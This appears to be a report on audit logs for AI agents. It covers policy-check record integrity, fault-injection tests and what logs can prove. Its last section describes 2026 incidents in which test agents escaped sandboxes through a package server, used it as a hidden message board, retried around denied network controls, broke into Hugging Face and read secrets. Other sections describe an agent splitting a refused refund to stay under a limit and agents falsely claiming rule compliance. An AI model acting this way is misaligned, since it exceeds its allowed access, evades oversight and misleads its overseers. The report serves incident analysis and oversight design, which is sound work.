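When the firm's own policy check blocks an action, it leaves no outside record. The nearest substitute is to compare the records of two components inside the firm, the harness's record of its requests and the policy check's record of its decisions. Shaw's experiment, described below, relies on this kind of comparison.

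### How a hash chain works and what it misses

Many systems protect the integrity of a log with a hash chain, in which each entry carries a hash that also depends on the entry before it. In the system that Shaw tested, each customer organisation has its own chain, computed as

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ JCS(eᵢ))

Here eᵢ is entry number i, and JCS writes it in a standard form so that equal entries always produce identical text. The symbol ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end, and SHA-256 is the hash function. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀.

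Suppose the shop's log has six entries, and entry 3 records the blocked refund of $450. The chain works like this:

1. The software joins h₂ to entry 3, hashes the result and stores it as h₃.
2. It joins h₃ to entry 4 to compute h₄, and continues in the same way up to h₆.
3. To verify the log, an auditor starts from h₀, recomputes every hash and compares it with the stored one. The auditor also checks that the entry numbers have no gaps.

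If someone later changes $450 to $400, the recomputed h₃ no longer matches. If someone deletes entry 3, the numbering has a gap and h₄ no longer matches. A person who controls the whole log could recompute every hash from entry 3 onwards, so the auditor also needs a copy of a later hash kept by someone else.

Suppose a database crash destroys entries 5 and 6. The auditor recomputes h₁ to h₄ and they all match, and the entry numbers run from 1 to 4 without a gap. The chain verifies because no hash depends on later entries, so nothing in entry 4 shows that entry 5 existed. Crashes are most likely to destroy the newest entries, because those may not have been written to disk yet.

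A checkpoint, a signed summary of the log up to some entry, can reveal this loss if someone outside the system keeps it, but only for the entries it covers. In Shaw's exported logs, up to several hundred of the newest entries had no checkpoint yet.

Testers can easily overlook a verifier's failure to detect missing entries at the end of a log. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system whose verifier caught every attack in tests that removed pieces from the middle of exported logs, but still accepted a log cut off at its end. The verifier now checks a signature over the list of the log's segments, so it can detect when the last ones are missing.

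### Recording before answering

The surest way to avoid losing the record of an action is to store the record before allowing the action. Beshane (2026) explains in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* why the action has to wait. If the policy check allows a call before the record is on disk, the agent can act while the only evidence is in memory, and a crash during that interval erases it. Faster software can shorten the interval but can't eliminate it.

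Beshane's prototype lets the caller choose whether to wait for the record to reach the disk, and it signs a receipt for each decision showing whether the record had done so. With four threads on one computer, the prototype handled 27,193 requests a second at a median of 0.14 milliseconds each without waiting, and about 242 a second at a median of 16 milliseconds when it waited every time. If a write fails, the prototype stops instead of leaving a gap in the numbering.

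The policy check in Oathpost, the product that Shaw tested, always writes its decision to a database and waits for confirmation that the entry is on disk before building its answer. If any step fails, it returns the error "service unavailable" instead of a decision.

The software that asked for the decision then applies a fail mode, which the firm sets for each agent role. If the role is fail-closed, the software refuses the call. If the role is fail-open, the software writes a gap marker, an entry stating that the call ran without a decision, to a file on its own disk and then runs the call. It sends the marker to the central log later.

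Part of a check can fail too. Oathpost keeps counters, such as the number of recent calls, in a separate store. When that store was down, Oathpost still made decisions for roles that were only being observed. It recorded the rules it couldn't apply as "not evaluated" rather than as passed.

### Shaw's fault tests

Shaw tested whether Oathpost's records stay complete when the systems it depends on break. The tests check five properties:

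1. Every decision that a client received appears in the chain once, with the outcome that the client was told.
2. The chain never contains two decisions for the same request.
3. Every decision record belongs to a request that a client really sent.
4. The chain verifies and its numbering has no gaps.
5. A call by an enforcing, fail-closed role runs only after a recorded ALLOW, and every call by an observing, fail-open role that runs leaves either a decision record or a gap marker.

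Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault. Three of them stopped, killed or froze the database, and four cut or slowed the network connection to it. The others filled the storage for the records, killed the policy check, or killed or froze either the policy engine or the store of counters. Shaw ran each fault five times and a control with no fault five times, for a total of 70 runs. Each run lasted 75 seconds, with about 30 requests a second. Most faults lasted 20 seconds, but in the runs that tested the policy check, Shaw killed it three times and restarted it immediately each time.

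Every request carried a unique identifier, and the clients kept their own record of each answer. After each run, a separate program compared that record with the chain. Across 155,946 requests, the program found no returned decision missing from the chain, no request recorded twice and no record without a request. All 70 chains passed verification.

To check that the program could detect lost decisions, Shaw changed a database setting so that the database confirmed each entry before writing it to disk, then killed the database in five runs. The program found seven decisions that clients had received but that were missing from the chain, with at least one in every run. All five chains still passed verification. If one of the seven had allowed a refund, an auditor would have found an intact log with no record of who authorised the payment.

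The main tests showed no violations, but they could have missed a rare one. The dangerous moments are the fractions of a second around each fault, and Shaw caused most faults only five times.

### Decisions that arrived late or not at all

Some records described decisions that the client never received, or received too late. The table sorts all 155,946 requests by what the client received and what the chain contained.

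| What the client received | Chain has a decision record | Chain has none |
|---|---|---|
| A decision within 2 seconds | 120,564 | 0 |
| A decision after more than 2 seconds | 4,548 | 0 |
| An error and no decision | 1 | 29,165 |
| No answer | 287 | 1,381 |

The two-second limit matters because Oathpost's client library then stops waiting and applies the fail mode. Most of the 4,548 late decisions had one of two causes. Some requests queued during an outage, and the policy check decided and recorded them once service returned. Others were slow because the policy check kept waiting for the broken counter store. In the 287 unanswered cases, the policy check stored a decision, but the client stopped waiting or the connection failed before the answer arrived.

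In the remaining case, the database stored an ALLOW just as it crashed, so the policy check never received the confirmation and returned an error. Shaw concludes from reading the code that a retry after such an error could produce a second record of the same call, though this never happened in the tests.

Altogether, about one decision record in 26 described a decision that hadn't reached the client in time. All of these records came from runs with deliberately introduced faults. But investigators are most likely to need the log when systems fail, which is also when these mismatches occur. A fail-closed agent would not have made any of these calls, even where the chain records an ALLOW. The chain therefore lists decisions, not actions carried out. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a design for a similar policy check, defines a complete log as one where every outside effect has an earlier decision,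 but a decision need not lead to an effect.

Shaw also tested the client library itself, with 17,810 calls in 20 runs. No call ran under an enforcing, fail-closed role without a recorded ALLOW. Every call that ran under an observing, fail-open role left a decision record or a gap marker, and 65 calls left both. In those 65 cases, the library stopped waiting for the policy check, wrote a gap marker and ran the call, and the policy check then recorded its decision late. Anyone adding up checked and unchecked actions would count these calls twice. Shaw suggests two changes but tested neither. The gap marker could identify the request that the library gave up on, and the client could send its deadline with each request so that the policy check would refuse expired requests.

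### Why an attempt needs two records

A decision record can't show whether an allowed action took effect, so the log also needs an outcome record. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested what happens without one. Xu's software writes one entry before it sends an action to another system and a second when the action is complete. After a crash, it queries the other system to find out what happened.

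Xu crashed the software at chosen points and removed some of its features. In one comparison, without the two entries and the features connected with them, all 170 actions took effect but had no final entry. The full version had no such cases. In another test, Xu kept the entries but stopped the software from checking the other system to find out what had happened. After all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, the software couldn't determine whether the action had taken effect. No action happened twice in that test, because the other system recognised repeated requests, so duplicates can be prevented even when the software can't find out what happened.

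Read together, the two records have different meanings depending on which of them exist:

| Decision record | Outcome record | What an investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Confirmed by the tool's owner | The action took effect |
| Allowed | "Not sent" | The client gave up before acting |
| Allowed | None, or "unknown" | The action may have taken effect, so someone has to ask the tool's owner |
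| Denied, and the denial was enforced | None | The policy check blocked the action |
| Gap marker | Confirmed by the tool's owner | The action ran without a decision |
| None | Confirmed by the tool's owner | The action bypassed the policy check, or the log lost the decision |

The shop's log has an ALLOW for the second $225 refund but no answer from the payment company. If the log recorded only decisions, this refund would look the same as the first, which the company confirmed.

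The two records must also describe the same action. Arslan found a fault in Janus that let an agent request approval for a payment of 100, wait for a person to approve it, and then pay 1,000,000. The log contained every step, and it passed an audit that rechecked each decision separately, because each entry was valid by itself. Arslan fixed the fault by tying each approval to the exact details the person was asked about, then had to block five other ways to make the same swap.

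### What the guarantee costs

At low load, storing the record took roughly 13 of the 29 milliseconds of server time that Shaw measured for each decision, or about 45%. When 99% of answers had to arrive within half a second, one customer organisation could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second, with a range of 19.4 to 63.9 across five repetitions. The rate is limited because each hash depends on the one before, so the software must add entries to a chain one at a time. Four organisations with separate chains together completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one.

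Waiting for the disk cut the number of requests per second by a factor of more than 100 in Beshane's prototype, but it slowed Oathpost very little in Shaw's tests. There, the wait took only about 2.5 of the 13 milliseconds, and removing it raised the median limit from 58.5 to 59.6 decisions a second. The results probably differ because Beshane's prototype does little besides write to a file, while Oathpost also exchanges several messages with a database for each entry. The setting that lost seven decisions therefore gained almost no speed on Shaw's machine. Moving the database further away would have a larger effect, since Shaw calculates that an extra 3 milliseconds per exchange would roughly halve the limit.

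A rate of 58.5 decisions a second is about five million a day, which is far more than a shop's support agents are likely to need but could be too low for a large company. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's gateway for requests to language models, where a single workload has reached 60,000 requests a minute, or 1,000 a second. The comparison is rough, because Shaw ran everything on one laptop that was also in ordinary use.

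The laptop affects the speeds more than the finding that no records went missing. That finding has other limits:

- **Honest operator.** Shaw assumes that the people running the system don't tamper with it. An administrator could delete the newest entries before a checkpoint covers them.
- **Coverage.** Shaw assumes that every call goes through the policy check. A call that takes another route leaves no record, however reliable the log is.
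- **Denials.** The enforcing role made only permitted calls. The observing role broke rules, but its calls were allowed to run anyway. The fault tests therefore never included a denial that actually blocked a call, although Oathpost stores every decision by the same steps.
- **Default settings.** Oathpost is fail-open unless a firm changes it, so the guarantee that no unrecorded call runs applies only to roles set to fail-closed.

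The tests also stopped software without cutting the power, and Shaw wrote both Oathpost and the program that checked it.

### Stopping work or continuing without a full record

When logging fails, a firm has to either halt its agents or risk letting them act without a record. The designs published in 2026 differ on which option to use.

Janus holds each call an agent makes through its proxy until the record of the decision is on disk. When developers build Janus into their own software instead, Janus relies on that software to block refused calls. Arslan killed parts of the system 225 times during test workflows, and each workflow still reached the right result. More than 81,000 forced crashes of the log writer over 72 hours did not damage the log. But when Arslan killed the main server and switched to its copy, the new log was missing one in 40 confirmed entries and still passed verification.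 An entry saved to one disk can still be lost if the firm switches to a machine that never received it.

Shaw describes Tracekit, a system by Ghosh that sets the fail mode for each class of tool. If the component that signs records is unreachable, Tracekit blocks the tools in one class and lets those in another run, with a signed record of the gap added later. It lost no records in 30 forced crashes per mode. Ghosh notes that such crashes can't test for records lost between memory and disk, where Shaw's control lost its seven decisions.

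*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes software that records an agent's runs. By default, a fault in the recorder never stops the agent. The software keeps a count of unrecorded events in a separate file, which it seals with the rest of the record. An auditor can use the count to tell that the record is incomplete, but not to recover what the missing entries contained. Operators can instead choose a strict mode, which does not proceed after such a fault.

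The first version of PayPal's gateway kept usage records in a queue in memory. According to Sasidharan and colleagues, it lost records silently when the queue was full, when retries ran out, when a server shut down and when a client disconnected early. The gateway now writes them through the access log of its proxy, the software that all the traffic passes through. A crash can still lose a few seconds of entries, but the loss has a known limit. The new log also includes blocked requests and who made them.

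| System | What happens when it can't make the record |
|---|---|
| Beshane's prototype | It stops accepting requests |
| Janus, through its proxy | It holds the action |
| Oathpost | The client refuses the call, or runs it with a gap marker, depending on the role |
| Tracekit | It blocks some classes of tool and lets others run with a gap record |
| *NovaFabric*, by default | The agent continues, and the software counts the missing events |
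| PayPal's gateway | Requests continue, and a crash may lose a few seconds of entries |

The argument for stopping is that a firm can resume delayed work later but often can't recreate lost evidence. Logs also tend to fail when other things are going wrong, so the missing period may be the one that investigators care about most. And if agents keep working without a log, an intruder has a reason to break the log before using an agent.

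The argument for continuing is that a fail-closed system makes all work depend on its record-keeping. When Shaw filled the storage for records, Oathpost soon refused every request until the test freed some space. Stopping can also leave actions half finished. Xu's software doesn't mark an action as complete without evidence, so when Xu made saving the evidence fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. The full version also ran at about one-seventh the speed of a simple fail-open one. These drawbacks would be hard to justify for an agent that only looks up delivery dates.

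A firm can keep an agent running through an outage and still know which calls went unchecked if it writes a gap marker containing the call's arguments before each one. Writing a single line to a local file and waiting for the disk took a median of 0.09 milliseconds on Shaw's laptop, compared with about 13 milliseconds for a full entry in the chain. A marker can't stop a bad payment, though, so it would make sense for the shop to make refunds fail-closed and order lookups fail-open with a gap marker.

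Until the client delivers its gap markers, they exist only on the machine where the agent's software runs. Shaw did not test what happens to them if that machine crashes too.

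## Which questions a log can and cannot answer

A log can have an entry for every call and still not show whether anyone approved a refund, if its entries have no field for approvals. An investigator therefore has to check both whether any entries are missing and whether the entries contain the facts needed to answer the question.

### Five conditions for a defensible verdict

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. The goal is accountability, which means someone can determine whether an agent complied with a policy and who was responsible if it didn't. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence and makes it available. Auditing is reconstructing events from that evidence. Accountability depends on auditability because even a skilled auditor can't make up for evidence the system never kept.

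In their framework, a defensible verdict has five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c is its context, ν is the finding on whether the action complied with a stated policy, r is the person or component responsible, and σ is whatever protects the record from alteration. Each part depends on its own condition.

| Condition | What the auditor has to establish | How the shop's log could fail |
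|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | It records a refund but not the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | What happened before and after | It leaves out the refusal of the $450 refund |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied | It has no field for the approver |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible | It names the refund tool but not the agent that called it |
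| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone has altered the record | An administrator can edit entries without leaving a trace |

The framework includes measures of how well a log meets each condition. For action recoverability, one measure is the share of relevant actions that have an entry, and another is the share of necessary details those entries contain. A log of completed refunds has entries for two of the shop's four refund calls, so it scores 50% on the first measure. A log that lists all four calls without their arguments scores 100% on that measure, but nobody could reconstruct a refund from it.

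Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the measure for lifecycle coverage can't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. If a log has no approval entries, perhaps nobody approved anything, or perhaps the software doesn't log approvals. Markers at the start and end of each phase might solve this, but Nian and colleagues leave it as an open problem.

A firm that wants to call its system auditable has to choose a minimum score for each measure, and the framework gives no guidance on how high to set it. Nian and colleagues also haven't fully audited a deployed system or proved that the five conditions are sufficient. For now, the framework works better as a checklist than as a test a system can pass.

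### When a missing field makes a rule undecidable

Nian and colleagues prove a narrower claim about rules that a program can check, such as "refunds above $400 need a person's approval". If such a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule.

An auditor can tell whether the rule was followed only if the log contains every field the rule depends on, here the amount and the approver. The auditor can collect these fields from any entry that might bear on the rule, including entries for approvals. If no entry names an approver, the auditor can't tell whether the rule was followed, and more entries of the same kind don't help.

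The paper calls this "not a deep result", and the proof follows almost directly from how the paper defines a decidable rule. The result matters in practice because leaving one field out of a log's format affects every rule that depends on that field.

Taken literally, the claim is too strong. If the shop's $400 limit applies to each payment, a $225 refund complies whether or not anyone approved it. The missing approver matters only for refunds above the limit.

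*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) defines what records can establish by considering every course of events that could have left exactly those records. The records support a violation if the rule was broken in all of them, and rule it out if the rule was broken in none. Otherwise the answer is unknown. The records rule out a violation for a $225 refund with no approver field. The answer is unknown for a completed $450 refund, because the records fit both a history in which a manager approved it and one in which nobody did.

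People easily confuse "unknown" with "no violation found". Suppose someone searches a shop's log of completed refunds for unapproved payments above $400. The search finds none, because the log's two entries are for $225 each. That result is accurate, but the shop would be wrong to report that its agent respected the limit, because the limit may apply to the whole order and the log doesn't record approvals.

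Han proves that deleting records from a log can turn a definite answer into "unknown" but can never turn "violation" into "no violation", as long as the audit doesn't treat a missing record as proof that nothing happened. Firms could use this to test their audit software by deleting entries from a log with a known violation and rerunning the audit. If the software then reports no violation, it is treating missing records as proof that nothing happened.

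Language models make a similar mistake when auditing. In Han's tests, when a model was given a general prompt, its conclusions were often more certain than the records justified. The problem mostly disappeared when the prompt stated what counts as a violation and which records could establish it.

Some evaluations already keep undecidable results separate. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of agents doing office work, leaves a run unscored if its judge can't decide one of the checks. Zhao and colleagues want auditors to also name the record that would have settled the question, so that the operator knows what to log next time.

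### The refund episode under three logs

The table shows what three versions of the shop's log would contain. The completed-only log records refunds that the payment company confirmed. The unlinked log records every call and its result. The linked log adds the rule behind each decision, the connections between attempts and the reason the session ended. The times, like the rest of the episode, are invented.

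| Event | Completed-only log | Unlinked log | Linked log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check refuses $450 | No entry | 14:02:07, order 118, $450, blocked | Call 3, order 118, $450. Denied: refunds above $400 need approval (policy version 12). Approver: none asked. Message to agent: "Refund denied" |
| The first $225 goes through | 14:02:11, order 118, $225, confirmed | 14:02:11, order 118, $225, confirmed | Call 4, order 118, $225. Follows call 3, part 1 of 2, key A. Allowed, no approval needed. Confirmed |
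| The second $225 gets no answer | No entry | 14:02:12, order 118, $225, no answer | Call 5, order 118, $225. Follows call 3, part 2 of 2, key B. Allowed, no approval needed. Effect unknown |
| The agent sends it again | 14:02:43, order 118, $225, confirmed | 14:02:43, order 118, $225, confirmed | Call 6, order 118, $225. Repeats call 5, key B. Allowed, no approval needed. Confirmed |
| The session ends | No entry | No entry | Agent finished the task |

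None of the logs contains the $4,500 draft, because it never became a tool call. The next table shows which questions an investigator could answer from each log alone. "Slower" means the answer takes extra work, such as matching entries by hand or finding an old policy file.

| Question | Completed-only log | Unlinked log | Linked log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent evade a limit? | Undecidable | Slower: the refusal and the smaller refunds appear, but not the rule | Shows the split, so the answer depends on what the limit covers |
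| Did the rule work? | Undecidable | Slower: something blocked $450, and the shop has to find out what | It stopped the single refund but not the two halves |
| Was the final refund a clean success? | Undecidable, though it looks like one | Slower: probably not, judging by the entries before it | No, it was part of the third attempt |
| How often does the agent err before correcting itself? | Counts only completed errors that the agent reversed | Slower: someone has to match the calls | Counts corrected calls, but not corrected drafts |
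| Did the customer receive the second $225 twice? | Undecidable | Undecidable, but the missing answer shows where to look | No, if the payment company honours keys |
| Who approved the refunds? | Undecidable | Undecidable | Nobody |
| Did the agent stop, or did something stop it? | Undecidable | Something blocked the $450 call, but the end of the session is undecidable | The check stopped the $450 call, and the agent ended the session |

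The completed-only log shows two $225 refunds but not the agent's earlier, refused request for the full $450. An investigator could add the refunds together but would have little reason to, because a customer who returned two $225 items from the same order would produce the same entries.

The unlinked log has twice as many entries, but it is no better for answering questions about approvals, because none of its entries has an approval field. Nian and colleagues' proof describes this situation.

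The linked log shows that the agent halved a refused amount, but not why it did so or whether the limit covered the whole order. To calculate an error rate, the shop would also need logs from many sessions.

### How often a clean result hides a problem

The question about clean success matters because agents often reach the right result while breaking the rules. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports tests in which agents changed customers' records in simulated shops and airlines. It counts a change as a "near miss" if the agent skipped a lookup that the policy required first but the task's final result was still correct. With a common agent design, 47.6% of the changes in the retail tasks and 25.4% in the airline tasks were near misses.

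The missing step can be as small as a calculator call. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with perfect scores and found 11 cases in which an agent did arithmetic in text, although its rules required a calculator tool. An agent that does this can still get the right totals, but it might get a later one wrong.

Han tested systems of several agents by deliberately breaking a rule about which evidence they could count. In one run, the software counted two copies of the same news story as separate sources when it should have counted them as one. The system still gave the right answer because a later agent noticed the duplication. The answer was correct in 43 of 72 such tests. A language model checking for broken rules found 26% of the violations from the agents' public messages and 63% from the internal records.

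These results come from simulated tasks, and many of the breaches would have harmed nobody. The results still show that a correct outcome is weak evidence that the agent followed the rules. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, noting that a pass or fail score can conceal dangerous actions.

### Slower or impossible

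A log can answer a question if different answers would have left different records, though someone may have to search for the answer. If the records would have been the same, as with the unlogged e-mail in Zhao and colleagues' proof, no analysis of them can settle the question.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, applies a similar test to questions a regulator might ask. In one example, an agent reads confidential documents about a deal, and another agent in the same organisation sends messages to a trading desk. Both agents are permitted to do this. A list of permitted actions can't show whether confidential information reached the traders, because the list would be the same either way. The log would also have to mark the documents as confidential and record which sources each message drew on.

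Janssen also asks whether a person could have intervened. To answer this, investigators need a log that records who had the authority to stop the action and how long they had to do so, not only that the action ran. Janssen has planned an experiment to test whether expert panels do better with such records than with plain logs, but hasn't reported results.

Several questions take longer to answer from the shop's unlinked log. An investigator can guess that the $225 refunds followed the refused $450 refund, since all concern order 118 and happened within a minute. Guessing works for one order, but across thousands, some guesses would be wrong.

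*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes shared identifiers that let an investigator retrieve a whole sequence and see which records are missing. This is a design claim, not a measured result. In the refund example, if the entry for call 5 disappeared, a link to it from call 6 would reveal the gap.

A question that is slow to answer can also become impossible to answer. To find out which rule blocked the $450, someone with the unlinked log needs the policy that was in force that day. If the shop has overwritten that policy, the answer may be lost. An answer may also be lost if another company holds the missing detail and deletes it before anyone asks.

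### The cost of recording at the time

Nian and colleagues argue that firms can collect this evidence while agents work, without slowing them much. They rely on a measurement of Aegis, the policy check that blocked all 48 test attacks. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) sent 1,000 consecutive tool calls through a local installation. The check added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to reply, so users would be unlikely to notice the delay.

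*Auditable Agents* presents the 8.3 milliseconds as the overhead of checking calls while keeping tamper-evident records. Yuan and colleagues list reading the arguments, the round trip to the check, classifying the call and applying the policy as parts of the measurement, but they don't mention signing the record or waiting until it is on disk. In Shaw's tests, storing the record alone took about 13 milliseconds. The 8.3 milliseconds are good evidence that checking each call is quick, but they don't show how much time it takes to keep a log that survives a crash.

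### Recovering information when the log is missing

In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) also ask what an auditor can recover if the log is gone. They studied teams of agents that produce a joint text. People may later copy that text into an e-mail or report, which separates it from the record of which agent wrote what.

The method works only if the agents mark their text as they write it. A language model chooses each token from a list of candidates with different probabilities. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes those probabilities, which leaves a statistical pattern over many tokens. An auditor who has all the keys slides a 64-token window along the text, scores each window against every key, and looks for the points where the best match changes from one agent to another.

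In the main experiment, teams of four, five or six agents worked in a chain, a star or a tree, with 484 samples for each arrangement. Using only the final text, the method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. It also recovered the order of the agents' passages, scoring 0.91–0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Two general language models without the keys got 19–32% of tokens right, little better than guessing. A statistical method that compared the text with a profile of each agent got 73–77% right without needing any marks.

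A second experiment tested whether this helps explain failures. It used failed runs in which the agent at fault and the decisive step were already known. The researchers removed the agents' names from the transcripts, or scrambled the breaks between their turns, and had a language model look for the cause in three ways. The ranges in the table cover all three.

| Transcript | Right agent, without marks | Right agent, with marks | Right step, without marks | Right step, with marks |
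|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 35–54% | 33–54% | 13–26% | 10–24% |
| Names removed | 0–4% | 22–24% | 3–10% | 4–15% |
| Breaks scrambled | 25–34% | 35–37% | 2–14% | 2–19% |

With the names removed, the marks raised the share of correctly identified agents from almost nothing to nearly a quarter. This comparison favors the marks, because a model can hardly name the right agent from a transcript without names. The marks did little to help find the decisive step.

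Replacing personal details such as names and e-mail addresses with placeholders made almost no difference to the method. Rewriting did more damage, and token accuracy fell by about 6% when the researchers replaced a tenth of the passages with unmarked text. They didn't test what happens when someone deliberately removes or forges the marks.

The experiments recovered who wrote which text, but not tool calls, arguments, approvals or refusals. Nian and colleagues conclude that such recovery can't show whether an agent followed a policy and can't repair an altered record. Signing an altered log doesn't repair it either, because the signature protects only what the log contains when it is signed. For the shop, which has a single agent, the method would confirm that the agent wrote its closing message to the customer, but it wouldn't reveal the refused $450.

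The marks are also a record that someone has to arrange in advance. These results therefore don't contradict *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey which concludes that later analysis can't faithfully recover evidence the software failed to record. A firm that rents a model from a provider usually can't add the marks, because it doesn't control how the model chooses each token.

### Evidence held by other systems

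The agent's log is rarely the only evidence. The payment company has its own record of refunds, which would show whether the customer received $450 or $675. That record is better evidence on this question than any of the shop's three logs, because the shop can't edit it. It might also show that the agent sent the second refund twice, since both requests carried key B.

Zhao and colleagues describe an invented firm whose agent e-mails documents to outsiders. Separate records can help establish whether each e-mail followed the firm's policy. For one e-mail, an authorisation server recorded a person's approval of the recipient and the attachment. Four seconds later, the mail gateway recorded the delivery of that attachment to that recipient. The agent's log was consistent with both records, so an auditor could conclude that the e-mail followed the policy. For another e-mail, the agent's log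 contained a user's confirmation in a chat window, but the server had no record of approval. If the server's log is complete, that e-mail broke the policy despite the user's confirmation.

The agent's entry for a third e-mail listed no approval, and the outside record, the server's log for that hour, was lost during a move to new storage. Zhao and colleagues treat this e-mail as undecidable because a person may have given an approval that the surviving records don't show.

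Outside systems help much less with actions that never reached them, such as the refused $450 refund. The payment company's records show what happened to the refunds that did reach it, but not why the shop allowed them. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that the evidence for one decision is often spread across agent logs, tool logs and messages, with no common identifier. Someone then has to match the records, as with the unlinked log.

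The agent's own account can't fill these gaps. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tested whether agents follow long sets of workplace rules. In nearly every failed run, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken.

The most promising outside source for refused calls is the traffic between the harness and the model. *Hearsay* examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness wrote the record. Readers could name the fault from that record in up to nine runs out of ten, but the best reader noticed only half of the researchers' alterations. The record became checkable when the researchers also kept a separate ledger of the traffic between harness and model.

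The shop's refused refund passes that point twice, first as the call the model writes and then as the refusal the harness returns. So the model's provider may be able to supply a copy even though the payment company can't, if it keeps such traffic and is willing to release it. The shop could also run its own ledger at that point. Either copy would record the refusal only as the message the agent received. If that message was "Refund denied", the copy would show that something stopped the $450 refund, but not which rule stopped it or whether anyone was asked to approve it.

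## What the records showed and lacked in the 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its test transcripts and found that Claude models had also broken into other organisations' systems. Investigators had to work out from logs what the agents had done, including what they had tried and failed to do. Some of the evidence was missing or false, but the longest delays involved existing records that nobody had looked for or acted on.

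### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software through a specified weakness. Each agent ran in its own sandbox with no direct internet access, but all could reach a shared server that supplied software packages. They learned to use it as a message board and a route to the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the following dates, some from earlier training runs.

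| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent without internet access tried to reach outside files through the package server and failed | The report describes no response |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator rights on the server, and agent activity set off a security alert | Responders traced the alert to ExploitGym and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
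| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity made the server unavailable | Responders found the break-in, took the server offline and rebuilt it with fixes |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again, a day after the tests resumed | The report describes no response |
| 9 July | Network controls denied an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then got out through the server | The report describes no response |
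| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |

The report's closing table of key technical events omits the failed attempt of 8 May, the alert of 27 June and the denied attempt of 9 July, all of which appear only in the main text. Someone who read only the table would learn mostly what the agents achieved and would miss several points at which OpenAI might have noticed the problem.

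The 8 May attempt was one failed request in a training run, from an agent whose task OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. Sandboxes often block requests, so a reviewer who noticed this one would have had little reason at the time to expect a break-in two months later.

By 27 June the case for stepping in was much stronger. Responders knew that agents were using the server to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, and another team had seen similar behaviour a month earlier. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but it doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue.

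Stopping the run might not have been enough, though. OpenAI removed a shared credential and blocked the flaws that agents had used, then resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server had failed, which could easily have been mistaken for proof that the repair worked. About 35 hours later, agents were on the internet again, and they then exploited a previously unknown flaw in the server.

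Earlier review would therefore have helped most if it had changed what responders thought the problem was. In early July, they were repairing a server with a security flaw. Incident response leaders did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. Together, the failed and successful attempts since May pointed to the wider problem that agents with tasks they couldn't finish kept looking for ways out and shared what they found. To see this, someone would have had to link attempts from separate training runs and tests.

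Counting failures by task might have helped too. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. So many failed attempts were a sign that an agent might look for another way to pass, although OpenAI worked this out only afterwards.

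The denial on 9 July was a more specific warning than the one in May. The agent had already taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox when OpenAI's network controls denied it a connection. It then modified its attempt, retried, and got out by another route. Agents first extracted data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so reviewing the denial promptly would have given staff about a day to act.

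OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the monitoring also reads the agents' reasoning, so the claim doesn't show whether reviewing blocked attempts alone would have worked. OpenAI also expanded the monitoring after learning what this kind of incident looks like, and the report doesn't give the number of false alarms it produces.

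An alert also has to lead to action. On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert at 12:03 UTC and the first steps to stop the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under that rule, the 27 June alert would probably have led to a pause, since responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

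OpenAI linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion by comparing records. On 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced, and had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and the credentials served as a shared identifier for matching their records.

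### What METR and Redwood Research could establish

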